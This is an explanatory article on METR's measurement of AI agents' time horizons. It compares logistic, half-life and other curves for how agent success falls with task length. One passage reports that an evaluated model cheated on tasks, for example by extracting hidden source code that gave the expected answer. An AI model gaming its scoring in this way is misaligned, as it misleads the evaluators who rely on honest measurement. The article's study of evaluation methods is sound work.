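# How AI agent success rates decline as tasks get longer

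## Task length, success rate and the curve between them

AI agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools, read the results and choose what to do next. The best agents of spring 2025 almost never failed at programming questions that take a person a few seconds. They solved about half of the tasks that take an hour or two, and fewer than half of a set of research problems that take a working day.

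Plotting the decline in success rate against task length has become a common way to describe an agent's capability. The usual summary of the curve is its time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Researchers disagree about the curve's shape, which matters in practice because two curves that both pass through 50 percent at one hour can give very different chances of success on a five-minute task or a week-long one.

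Much of the evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each agent relating its success rate to task length. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but METR's later updates are mostly blog posts.

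### Agents, runs and scores

The software around the model, often called a scaffold, runs the model in a loop. In the basic scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used for most models, the model writes one command, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output, repeating until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. Each attempt is called a run. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. METR therefore makes several runs per task, about eight in the original paper and six according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new measurements.

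Each task consists of instructions, starting files and a program that scores the result. Many of these programs return only pass or fail. When a program returns a grade instead, METR converts it to pass or fail using a threshold that represents human performance. For most tasks, this threshold is the target score that the human testers also had to reach.

Automatic scoring limits the suite to work that a program can check, and an agent can sometimes pass the check without doing the task. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and human reviewers decide whether to re-score them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated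 the runs with detected cheating.

### Human time

Task length here means the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. Kwa and colleagues wanted a unit that would outlast any single test, since agents master most benchmarks within a few years and a score of 60 percent on one is a poor guide to a score on another. Measuring tasks in human time puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale.

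Rating difficulty by people's completion times also keeps the rating independent of the agents, so METR can compute each agent's horizon separately. By contrast, item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, normally estimates a question's difficulty from the answers of everyone who sat the exam, so one candidate's score can depend on the other candidates' answers.

The people are contractors with about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For the longer tasks, they work in the same computing environment as the agents, record their screens, and earn bonuses for success and speed. METR then takes the geometric mean of the n successful attempts' times, multiplying them together and taking the nth root. For example, times of 10, 20 and 80 minutes give a human time of about 25 minutes, while their ordinary average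 is about 37. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because it predicts agents' success better and because people's times on a task spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. In a January 2026 note on its method's limitations, METR estimates that using the ordinary average would lengthen the times by about 25 percent.

The calculation of task length leaves out failed human attempts. Contractors often gave up for reasons that have no bearing on agents, such as boredom or the prospect of better pay on the next task. Leaving out these attempts probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. In an unreviewed preprint, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that tasks typically have about four human attempts each, and that 29 percent of tasks have no usable timing and rely on an expert's estimate instead.

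METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, since someone who knows the project can be much quicker. In one check on METR's own code, a contractor took 81 minutes to make a repair that a maintainer made in five.

### METR's tasks

The suite joins three collections. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) contributes 66 single-step questions that take between one and 30 seconds, such as which of four files most likely contains a password. METR's staff timed these in a purpose-built web app, because the ordinary set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement. HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, covers the range from one minute to 30 hours with problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench adds seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, and METR assigns each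 of them a flat eight hours. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out a data conversion from examples and write a script for it |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30 |

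METR counts work as one long task only if its parts depend on one another. Such a task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

METR has twice released the suite and its run data in the form most analyses use. The first release, TH1.0 of March 2025, has 170 tasks, 97 of them from HCAST. (HCAST as a whole has 189 tasks in 78 families of related problems, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a study of models working without written-out reasoning.) For the second release, TH1.1 of January 2026, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, dropped 15 tasks and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though most of these have estimated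 times.

A model's time horizon depends on the set of tasks used to measure it, and the estimates changed when the task suite did. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from late 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance variation between runs.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Analyses from before that date could use only METR's two earlier data releases.

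### From one task to a curve

One HCAST task gives the agent nested folders of research papers and asks how many tasks the best-performing agent completed "according to the AR report". The answer, "four", is in the files. METR's human testers needed 24 minutes to find it. In a side experiment by Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, answered correctly in 34 percent of its runs. It often searched the files for "AR report", found nothing because the document is called the "ARA report", and guessed.

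On the graph for o1, this task is the point at 24 minutes and a 34 percent success rate. (The main data has eight runs per task, so only nine success rates are possible, from none out of eight to eight out of eight.) Across all the tasks, success rates tend to fall as task length increases, with a great deal of scatter.

The success curve, S(t), is the agent's average probability of completing tasks that take humans time t. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve, which falls in a smooth S-shape when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so that large families of similar tasks don't dominate the fit.

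A model's 50 percent time horizon, T50, is the task length at which its success curve S(t) crosses 50 percent. For o1 this is 39 minutes. T80 and T99 are defined the same way, at 80 and 99 percent. The equation S(t) = 0.5 has a unique solution only if the curve keeps falling as tasks get longer. At 24 minutes, o1's curve must be above 50 percent, so its 34 percent success rate on the 24-minute paper-search task is well below the curve, and the task is harder for o1 than its length would suggest.

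Such misses are common, and they affect what a success rate of 50 percent means. An agent with that rate on two-hour tasks might have an even chance on each one, or it might always solve half of them and never the other half. METR's results fall between these extremes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always solved roughly a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 models. When one agent tries the same task several times, the runs all agree in 83 percent of cases. If each run were an independent draw at the probability given by the fitted curve, they would all agree in about 60 percent. Much of an agent's success therefore depends on features of the task that human completion time does not capture.

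### Survival and hazard

Several of the rival curves come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines keep working. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance of lasting at least until time t. The hazard is the rate of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far.

Suppose 1,000 runs start a long task. After the part that takes a person ten minutes, 900 have made no fatal error. After twenty minutes' worth of work, 810 remain, and after thirty, 729 remain. The losses shrink from 100 to 90 to 81, but each is a tenth of the runs that were still going, so the hazard is constant at about 1 percent per minute. If the counts were instead 900, 855 and 829, the losses would be 10, 5 and 3 percent of the runs still going. The hazard would be falling, so a run that got through the first ten minutes would have better prospects than it had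 at the start.

The hazard is h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), where S′ is the slope of the survival curve S. Conversely, S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the total hazard accumulated up to t. Any success curve therefore implies a hazard function.

But the analogy with survival is limited, because METR's data show only whether each run succeeded, and each task has only one length. The value of S at ten minutes comes from ten-minute tasks, and the value at thirty minutes comes from other tasks that may require different skills. A hazard computed from this curve describes how success differs between shorter and longer tasks, but not whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as it works through a single task.

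A real survival curve can never rise, because deaths are permanent, but a success curve could rise if a batch of 30-minute tasks turned out easier than a batch of 10-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian have to assume that the success curve always falls, and in METR's data they find that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Agents can also recover from errors, so a wrong command early in a run makes the run fail only if the agent never repairs the mistake. The records therefore have no obvious equivalent of "no failure so far".

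### What a time horizon is not

METR's note on limitations describes an agent's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour the agent can replace with a 50 percent success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and an agent that completes such a task is typically several times faster. The most common misreading, which the note addresses first, is that the horizon measures how long an agent can work alone.

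An agent's time horizon also does not mean that people can safely delegate every shorter task to it. An agent with a one-hour horizon fails half of the one-hour tasks and a smaller share of the half-hour ones. METR notes that some work needs a success rate of 98 percent or more before automating it is worthwhile, especially where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that people can hand over. The agent may need help half as often, but its failures are likely to be more complicated and take more human labour each time.

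The figure is also much less precise than it looks in headlines. On the first release of the suite, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the note, it was unclear whether the true value was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. On the second release, METR's estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under three hours to just over twelve. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

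## The logistic curve and its power-law tail

METR fits each agent's results with a logistic curve that has two parameters, the horizon T50 and the slope β, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Any other figure read off the curve, such as the chance of success on a week-long task, follows from these two parameters and the choice of a logistic shape.

The model is easiest to follow in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, and 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. Kwa and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

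ln[S(t) / (1 − S(t))] = β · (ln T50 − ln t)

At t = T50 the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even. Taking exponentials of both sides gives S(t) / (1 − S(t)) = (T50/t)^β, and solving for S(t) gives

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. Doubling the task length t multiplies (t/T50)^β by 2^β, which divides the odds of success by 2^β, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from one day to two. A slope β of 1 halves the odds with each doubling, and a slope of 0.6 divides them by about 1.5. Some analyses, including Nguyen and Fithian's, use the base-2 logarithm of time, so a slope of 1 here is 0.693 there.

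Setting S(t) equal to a chosen success rate p and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

Tp = T50 · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

T80 is therefore T50 divided by 4^(1/β), and T99 is T50 divided by 99^(1/β). METR calculates its published T80 figures from the first formula rather than separately measuring where an agent's success rate reaches 80 percent.

### Fitting the curve

METR fits each agent's curve separately by maximum likelihood, choosing the T50 and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. If an agent succeeds in a share s of its runs on a task, and the curve gives a success probability p for a task of that length, the task's score is s·ln p + (1 − s)·ln(1 − p). METR multiplies each score by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in that task's family, and selects the curve with the highest total. A family of 16 related tasks therefore has as much influence as four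 unrelated ones.

This kind of scoring penalises confident errors heavily. The penalty for a failure is 0.69 points if the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success, but 6.9 points, ten times as much, if it gives a 99.9 percent chance. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve.

The method assumes that runs are independent once the task's length is known. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption "certainly wrong", since repeated runs of one task agree far more often than independent runs would, but they add that the fitted curve may still be right. The curve describes average success at each length, and correlation between runs doesn't bias that average. It does make the average less precise, because eight runs of one task provide less information than single runs of eight tasks.

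METR therefore estimates its margins of error with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data. Kwa and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial datasets by drawing task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. They refitted the curve to each dataset to see how much the horizon depends on which tasks and runs were in the data. A draw with many easy tasks raises every agent's horizon at once, so Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the growth trend than in any single agent's horizon.

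These refits all use a logistic curve, so the resulting interval does not account for the possibility that the true curve has a different shape. It also does not account for errors in the human times, which METR lists as an important omission in a March 2026 note.

The same note describes a mistake in the fitting. Until that month, the calculation included a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting this lowered the T50 of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones. METR also tried fitting a single slope for all agents. This predicted success on task families left out of the fit better than separate slopes did, which suggests that the data determine any one agent's slope rather poorly.

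### A worked example

For an agent with T50 = 60 minutes and β = 1, the curve simplifies to S(t) = 60/(60 + t), with t in minutes.

| Human time | Odds of success | Success rate | T50/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99 to 1 | 99% | – |
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% | – |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% | 12.5% |
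| 16 hours | 1 to 16 | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| 40 hours | 1 to 40 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, but its T80 is 15 minutes and its T99 is about 36 seconds. Tasks must therefore be about a hundred times shorter for its success rate to rise from 50% to 99%.

These figures are close to those of a real agent from early 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the post that announced the original results, gives Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about one hour. The original estimates were 59 minutes for T50 and 15 minutes for T80. Since T50/T80 equals 4^(1/β), the slope is ln 4 / ln(59/15), or about 1.01. Because both horizons are rounded to whole minutes, the slope could be anywhere between 0.98 and 1.04. The post also describes the best models of the time as reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes, which agrees with the curve's T95 of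 about three minutes.

Other agents of that period had similar or flatter curves. Kwa and colleagues report that T50 was four to six times as long as T80, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1.

### Very long and very short tasks

For tasks much longer than T50, (t/T50)^β is so much larger than the 1 in the denominator that the success rate is close to (T50/t)^β, which is a power law. The last column of the table shows this approximation for the example agent. It is poor at two hours, but by 40 hours it is within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact success rate.

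Under a power law, each doubling of task length multiplies the success rate by about the same factor, 2^(−β). The example agent would complete one in 41 tasks that take a working week, one in 168 that take a working month of 167 hours, and about one in 2,000 that take a working year of 2,000 hours. Under an exponential curve, every extra hour would cut the success rate by the same factor, and the agent would complete almost none of these tasks.

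The failure rate, 1 − S(t), also follows a power law on short tasks. When t is much smaller than T50, it is close to (t/T50)^β, so the example agent would fail 1 percent of 36-second tasks and 0.1 percent of 3.6-second tasks.

The curve is symmetric, so an agent's success rate on tasks eight times as long as T50 equals its failure rate on tasks one-eighth as long as T50. With a T50 of one hour, the agent completes 11 percent of eight-hour tasks and fails 11 percent of those that take seven and a half minutes. This symmetry comes from the formula, which uses a single β for both short and long tasks. There is no obvious reason why an agent's failure rate on seven-minute tasks should determine its chances on a day-long project. Since METR's suite contains many short tasks and none longer than 30 hours, the curve's values for very long tasks depend largely on the agent's record on shorter ones.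 METR acknowledges that its data do not "meaningfully" constrain the right-hand tail.

The logistic curve is already inaccurate for short tasks. Kwa and colleagues call the fit "fairly good" but note a sharp drop in success rates at about one minute, where the single-step SWAA questions give way to HCAST tasks. The original GPT-4 solved 98 percent of the SWAA questions and 23 percent of the HCAST tasks, and a smooth curve can't closely follow that drop. METR also finds that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and do so more often than the formula predicts. In one alternative fit, it multiplied all the success probabilities by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has at least a 0.5 percent chance of failure.

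METR's "thin" tail at the short end of the logistic curve and the heavy power-law tail described above are the same decline in failure rate, measured on different time axes. Statisticians call a tail thin when it shrinks exponentially, as the failure rate does when task length is measured in doublings. The same decline is a power law when length is measured in minutes, and they usually call power-law tails heavy.

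The seven eight-hour RE-Bench tasks in the original data allow a rough check of the curve at the long end. Kwa and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 percent of its runs on them, while a logistic curve through its two original horizons gives 11 percent. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, succeeded in 40 percent, while a logistic curve with that horizon and a slope in the usual range gives 19 to 24 percent. The formula is too high for one agent and too low for the other, by a factor of about two or more each time. Seven tasks from one field are not enough to show whether the shape of the curve causes these errors.

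### The hazard behind the curve

The hazard follows from the definition h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t). Writing u for (t/T50)^β makes the success curve 1/(1 + u). Since u changes at the rate βu/t, −S′(t) equals (βu/t)/(1 + u)², and dividing by S(t) gives

h(t) = (β/t) · u/(1 + u)

The factor u/(1 + u) is the failure rate on tasks of length t. For tasks much longer than T50, this factor is close to 1, so the hazard is close to β/t. Doubling the length then halves the hazard, which is why the success rate declines as a power law instead of an exponential.

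For the example agent, the formula reduces to 1/(60 + t). The hazard starts at 1.7 percent per minute and falls to 0.83 percent at one hour and 0.19 percent at eight hours. The hazard falls throughout whenever the slope β is 1 or less, and if β is below 1, it grows without limit as t approaches zero. If β is above 1, the hazard starts at zero, rises to a peak at t = T50 · (β − 1)^(1/β), and then falls. With β = 2, the peak is at T50.

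*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, gives a quick way to tell the cases apart. The slope is 1 or less exactly when T80 is at most a quarter of T50. In the original paper, the agents' T80 was between a sixth and a quarter of T50, so by this test their hazards were falling or on the borderline.

The hazard can fall across tasks even if it stays constant within each one. Zhao shows that when β is 1 or less, exactly the same curve results if every task has a constant hazard and some tasks have a higher hazard than others.

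### Why the curve is logistic

Kwa and colleagues adapted the model from item response theory. The theory's standard two-parameter model gives the probability of a correct answer as a logistic function of a slope specific to the question times the difference between the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues use the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, so the agent's ability is the logarithm of T50, and the fit gives T50 directly in minutes. They also give each agent a slope instead of each task, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate because there are far fewer agents than tasks.

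A three-parameter version of the curve, used in testing, adds a chance of guessing correctly, which would keep the success rate from falling to zero. Kwa and colleagues leave out this guessing term. Only some of the SWAA questions are multiple-choice, with a 25 percent chance of guessing right, and the omission affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

These are good reasons to use a logistic curve to compare agents, but they concern the middle of the curve. An exam has to separate stronger candidates from weaker ones, and questions that almost everyone or almost no one answers correctly do little to help. A statistical model can therefore work well for exams even if its tails are wrong.

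A good fit in the middle also doesn't show that the curve is logistic, because many S-shaped curves are close together there. The table below compares three that all pass through 80 percent at 15 minutes, 50 percent at one hour and 20 percent at four hours. The normal curve, based on the bell-shaped distribution, has thinner tails than the logistic. The Cauchy curve, one of the alternatives METR tried, has much thicker tails.

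| Human time | Normal | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 34% | 33% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| 40 hours | 1.3% | 2.4% | 8.5% |
| 167 hours | 0.09% | 0.6% | 6.2% |

For two-hour tasks, the three curves differ by at most three percentage points. Measuring a success rate near one-third to within three points would take more than 900 independent tasks of that length, but METR's second release has 228 tasks across all lengths. For tasks that take a working month, the highest of the three success rates is more than 60 times the lowest.

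The data can still provide evidence against some curve shapes. When METR tested alternative curves on task families left out of the fit, several logistic variants and a Weibull curve predicted about equally well, and METR does not list the Cauchy curve among those that did. But the test covers only the task lengths in the suite, so it cannot show which curve is right for month-long tasks.

Very high success rates are hard to measure for a similar reason. Kwa and colleagues point out that measuring the horizon at a given success rate accurately requires many tasks of about that length, which the agent completes at about that rate. The example agent's T99 would require tasks of about 36 seconds, which fall in a gap in the original suite. Most SWAA questions take two to 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. The scoring would also have to be nearly free of errors, because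 if one task in a hundred were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 99 percent. METR does not report a T99, citing the number of very short tasks needed and the effect of broken ones.

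## The constant-hazard or half-life model

In the preprint *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, proposed a curve with one parameter instead of two. He asks why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour one, which looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row. His answer is that the agent has to complete both halves. If it has a 50 percent chance of completing each half, it has only a 25 percent chance of completing both.

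Ord suggests that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. The hazard is then constant, and the success rate falls exponentially with task length, just as the number of undecayed atoms in a radioactive sample falls with time. The horizon T50 becomes the agent's half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

### A chain of subtasks

The formula follows from a simple picture of how tasks are built. Suppose a task consists of N subtasks that each take a person d minutes. The agent completes each one with probability q, regardless of how the others went, and it must complete all of them. Its chance of completing the whole task is then q^N. A task of length t contains t/d subtasks, so

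S(t) = q^(t/d)

S(t) equals one half when t = d · ln 2 / (−ln q), so this value of t is T50. Solving for q gives q = 2^(−d/T50), and substituting this into S(t) gives S(t) = 2^(−t/T50), which no longer contains the subtask length d.

The predicted success rate therefore doesn't depend on how the task is divided into subtasks. The example agent, with a T50 of one hour, has an 89.1 percent chance of completing a ten-minute subtask, so its chance of completing all six in an hour-long task is 0.891 to the sixth power, or 50 percent. Ord also considers splitting the hour into one 20-minute subtask and forty one-minute subtasks. The agent has a 79.4 percent chance of completing the 20-minute subtask and a 98.85 percent chance of completing each one-minute subtask, and multiplying all 41 probabilities also gives 50 percent.

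This property amounts to the rule S(a + b) = S(a) · S(b), and among curves that fall steadily from 100 percent, only exponentials obey it at every length. For example, a logistic curve with a slope of 1 gives the example agent an 86 percent chance of success on a ten-minute task. The agent would then have a 40 percent chance of completing all six of six independent ten-minute tasks, but the same curve gives it a 50 percent chance on a one-hour task. If the logistic curve is right, a one-hour task must be easier for the agent than six separate ten-minute tasks.

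A constant hazard rate makes the exponential model memoryless. If an agent with a one-hour half-life has survived the first hour's worth of a long task, its chance of surviving the next hour's worth is 50 percent, the same as at the start. An atom behaves this way because nothing about it changes before it decays, but an agent accumulates information, half-finished code and possibly unnoticed mistakes. Ord says that memorylessness would be surprising in a reasoning agent.

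### What the half-life implies

In this model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so S(2t) = S(t)². An agent that completes 90 percent of tasks of a given length will complete 81 percent of tasks twice as long, and one that completes 10 percent will complete 1 percent.

Solving S(t) = p for the length gives the horizon at any success rate:

Tp = T50 · log₂(1/p)

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of T50 | Example agent, half-life | Example agent, logistic (β = 1) |
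|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15, or about 1/7 | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 52 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 5.2 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

On his website, Ord rounds the time horizons for 80%, 90%, 99% and 99.9% success to 1/3, 1/7, 1/70 and 1/700 of the 50% horizon. On very short tasks, the chance of failure is almost proportional to task length, so reducing it from 1% to 0.1% requires tasks about a tenth as long.

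Ord also converts these shares into waiting times. If horizons double every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues estimated for 2019 to 2025, the T80 of the best agents reaches a given length about one year after their T50 does. T90 reaches it after about two years, T99 after about four and T99.9 after about six, and each further nine adds about two years. These waits are proportional to the doubling time, so if horizons doubled every four months, each extra nine would take a little over one year.

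For short tasks, the half-life and logistic versions of the example agent are close. They separate on long ones:

| Human time | Half-life | Logistic (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |
| 40 hours | about 1 in a trillion | 2.4% |

The logistic and half-life models give similar results on short tasks because the logistic slope is 1. With a flatter slope of 0.8, the logistic T99 would be about 12 seconds, less than a quarter of the half-life figure.

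### The evidence for it

As evidence for the model, Ord drew exponential curves over METR's plots of success rate against task length for six agents, which already showed METR's fitted logistic curves. He judged that the exponential fitted better than the logistic for some agents, worse for others and about as well overall. He did not test this formally and left that for future work.

The curves are hard to tell apart by eye because few tasks lie where they differ. *how to game the metr plot*, a blog post about over-reading METR's results, counts 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original data and only six of two to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of those six. If each takes three hours and an agent either always or never solves a given task, the half-life version of the example agent would solve 12.5 percent of such tasks and miss all six with probability 45 percent. The logistic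 version would solve 25 percent and miss all six with probability 18 percent, so missing all six is only mild evidence for the half-life model.

Ord made one numerical check, using METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. T50 should be 3.1 times T80 under the half-life model, and it was about four times T80 in the estimates, which he considered close enough given the noise. The other agents fit less well, with ratios of four to six. Part of the gap may come from the penalty that METR later removed from its fits.

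The half-life model fits the seven RE-Bench tasks worse than the logistic curve, which was off by a factor of two or three. It predicts a 0.4 percent chance of success on an eight-hour task for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 percent for o3, roughly a tenth of their actual success rates of 4 and 40 percent. o3's result is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the tasks may be easier for agents than their uniform eight-hour rating suggests.

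METR found that T50 and T80 had doubled at nearly the same rate. The constant-hazard model predicts this if agents' half-lives keep doubling. But Ord points out, in the version of the paper on his website, that the same would hold for a survival curve of any shape. If progress stretches the whole curve sideways by some factor, all its horizons grow by that factor. Equal doubling times are therefore evidence that the curve has kept its shape, but not that the hazard is constant.

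### The argument from simplicity

The exponential and log-logistic curves looked about equally good, so Ord favored the exponential largely for its simplicity. It is the simplest survival curve, with one free parameter rather than the log-logistic's two, and he called it "substantially more likely *a priori*". Any other curve implies that the hazard changes systematically with time, and he didn't think the data warranted that assumption.

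The argument has some force, since a curve with two parameters will usually fit better than a curve with one, even when the second parameter means nothing. Statisticians correct for this by applying a penalty for each extra parameter. On the log-likelihood scale that METR's fit uses, the penalty is 1 point under the Akaike criterion and about 2.6 points under the Bayesian information criterion for a dataset of 170 tasks. Both penalties are small enough that a log-logistic curve that fitted an agent's results five points better would be preferred under either criterion, though an improvement of that size could easily go unnoticed on a plot.

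The count of parameters also depends on the story behind the curve. Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a blog post replying to Ord, gives an equally simple story that leads to a logistic curve. Longer tasks contain more subtasks, so they are also more likely to contain an especially hard one, and Hilton approximates the difficulty of a task by the difficulty of its hardest subtask. In his model, the task draws n random numbers and the agent draws m from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if the largest number is one of its own. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of success is m/(m + n). If n is proportional to task length, this becomes

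S(t) = 1/(1 + t/T50)

which is the logistic curve with β fixed at 1. (A Bradley–Terry model describes contests, such as chess games, in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' strengths.) Hilton's curve has one free parameter, just like Ord's, so simplicity can't decide between them.

Hilton then used METR's code to extract the fitted slopes. The slopes for 14 language models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, range from 0.71 to 1.13, and 12 are below 1. Hilton expects slopes slightly below 1 if his account is correct, because errors in the measured task lengths flatten a fitted curve.

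These slopes are lower than the half-life model predicts. On a plot of log odds against log time, an exponential curve falls at the rate ln 2 · (t/T50)/(1 − S(t)), which is about 1 on very short tasks, 1.39 at T50, and higher still on longer tasks. A logistic curve fitted to enough data from an agent that follows the half-life model would therefore have a slope above 1. The same errors in task length or the penalty in METR's original fit could pull the slope below 1, so the slopes in Hilton's table don't rule out the exponential. The estimates also vary with the data. Zhao estimates slopes above 1 for 15 of 32 models on TH1.0 but for only one of 20 on TH1.1.

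In his reply to Hilton, Ord described the constant-hazard model as a first-order approximation and "something of a null hypothesis for other approaches to beat", and he expected that one eventually would. He also thought it more natural for an agent to face subtasks one by one, with varying probabilities of success, than for its success to depend only on the hardest subtask. Hilton agreed that longer tasks probably have both more subtasks and harder ones, but thought the data too noisy to fit a model with both features.

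### Independent steps

The derivation assumes that the agent must complete every subtask and that success on one is independent of success on the others. Neither assumption holds for all work. An agent speeding up a slow program can try one optimisation, discard it and try another, so it can fail at a step and still complete the task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) fits an exponential to results on mathematics problems but cautions that such problems often depend on a single correct insight.

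If an agent's successes on different subtasks are correlated, the exponential underestimates its success rate on long tasks. An agent that understands a software library will probably get all the steps that use it right, while one that doesn't will get most of them wrong. In the extreme case where the six ten-minute parts of a one-hour task either all succeed or all fail, the example agent completes the task 89 percent of the time instead of 50. *AI ‘time horizons’ are mostly not about time*, a blog post that adopts Ord's chain of subtasks, adds that long tasks may repeat similar work or offer several routes to the goal. Either would make them easier than the chain implies.

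Dependence between steps can also make the success rate fall faster than exponentially, as when a wrong decision early in a project makes every later step harder.

Exponential decline does appear when researchers build tasks as chains. The preprint *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) lengthens the same task and compares three candidate curves. Geometric decay, the step-by-step form of the exponential, fits best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In one of the task families, a single misapplied early edit invalidates everything after it. The curve fits support the derivation, but they don't show how closely METR's tasks resemble such chains.

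### Recovery from errors

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many sequential subtasks. He also wrote that it suggests current agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes", but this inference is weaker than it looks because a constant hazard is compatible with any amount of recovery.

The hazard rate includes only the errors that an agent never repairs. An agent that makes 0.7 errors per hour of human time and repairs none of them has a half-life of ln 2/0.7, or about one hour. An agent that makes seven errors per hour and repairs 90 percent of them is also left with 0.7 fatal errors per hour, so it has the same half-life and the same exponential curve. *AI ‘time horizons’ are mostly not about time* makes the similar point that an agent's success rate on a subtask already includes its retries and repairs.

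The success curve would depart from an exponential if the rate of recovery changed as tasks got longer. The hazard would fall if an agent repaired mistakes more reliably as it became familiar with a project, and rise if uncorrected mistakes increasingly confused it. An exponential curve would suggest that neither effect dominates, but it wouldn't show whether the agent is good or bad at recovering from mistakes.

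The run records give more direct information about recovery than the shape of the curve does. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 version from late 2023, but only 2 of 32 by o1. The two samples aren't strictly comparable because o1 fails on harder tasks, but Kwa and colleagues concluded that newer models adapt to their mistakes much better. In the half-life model, this improvement would lengthen the half-life but leave the curve exponential. Half of o1's failures were tasks it abandoned too early, which is hard to see as a random slip that is equally likely in every minute.

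### Equal difficulty per minute

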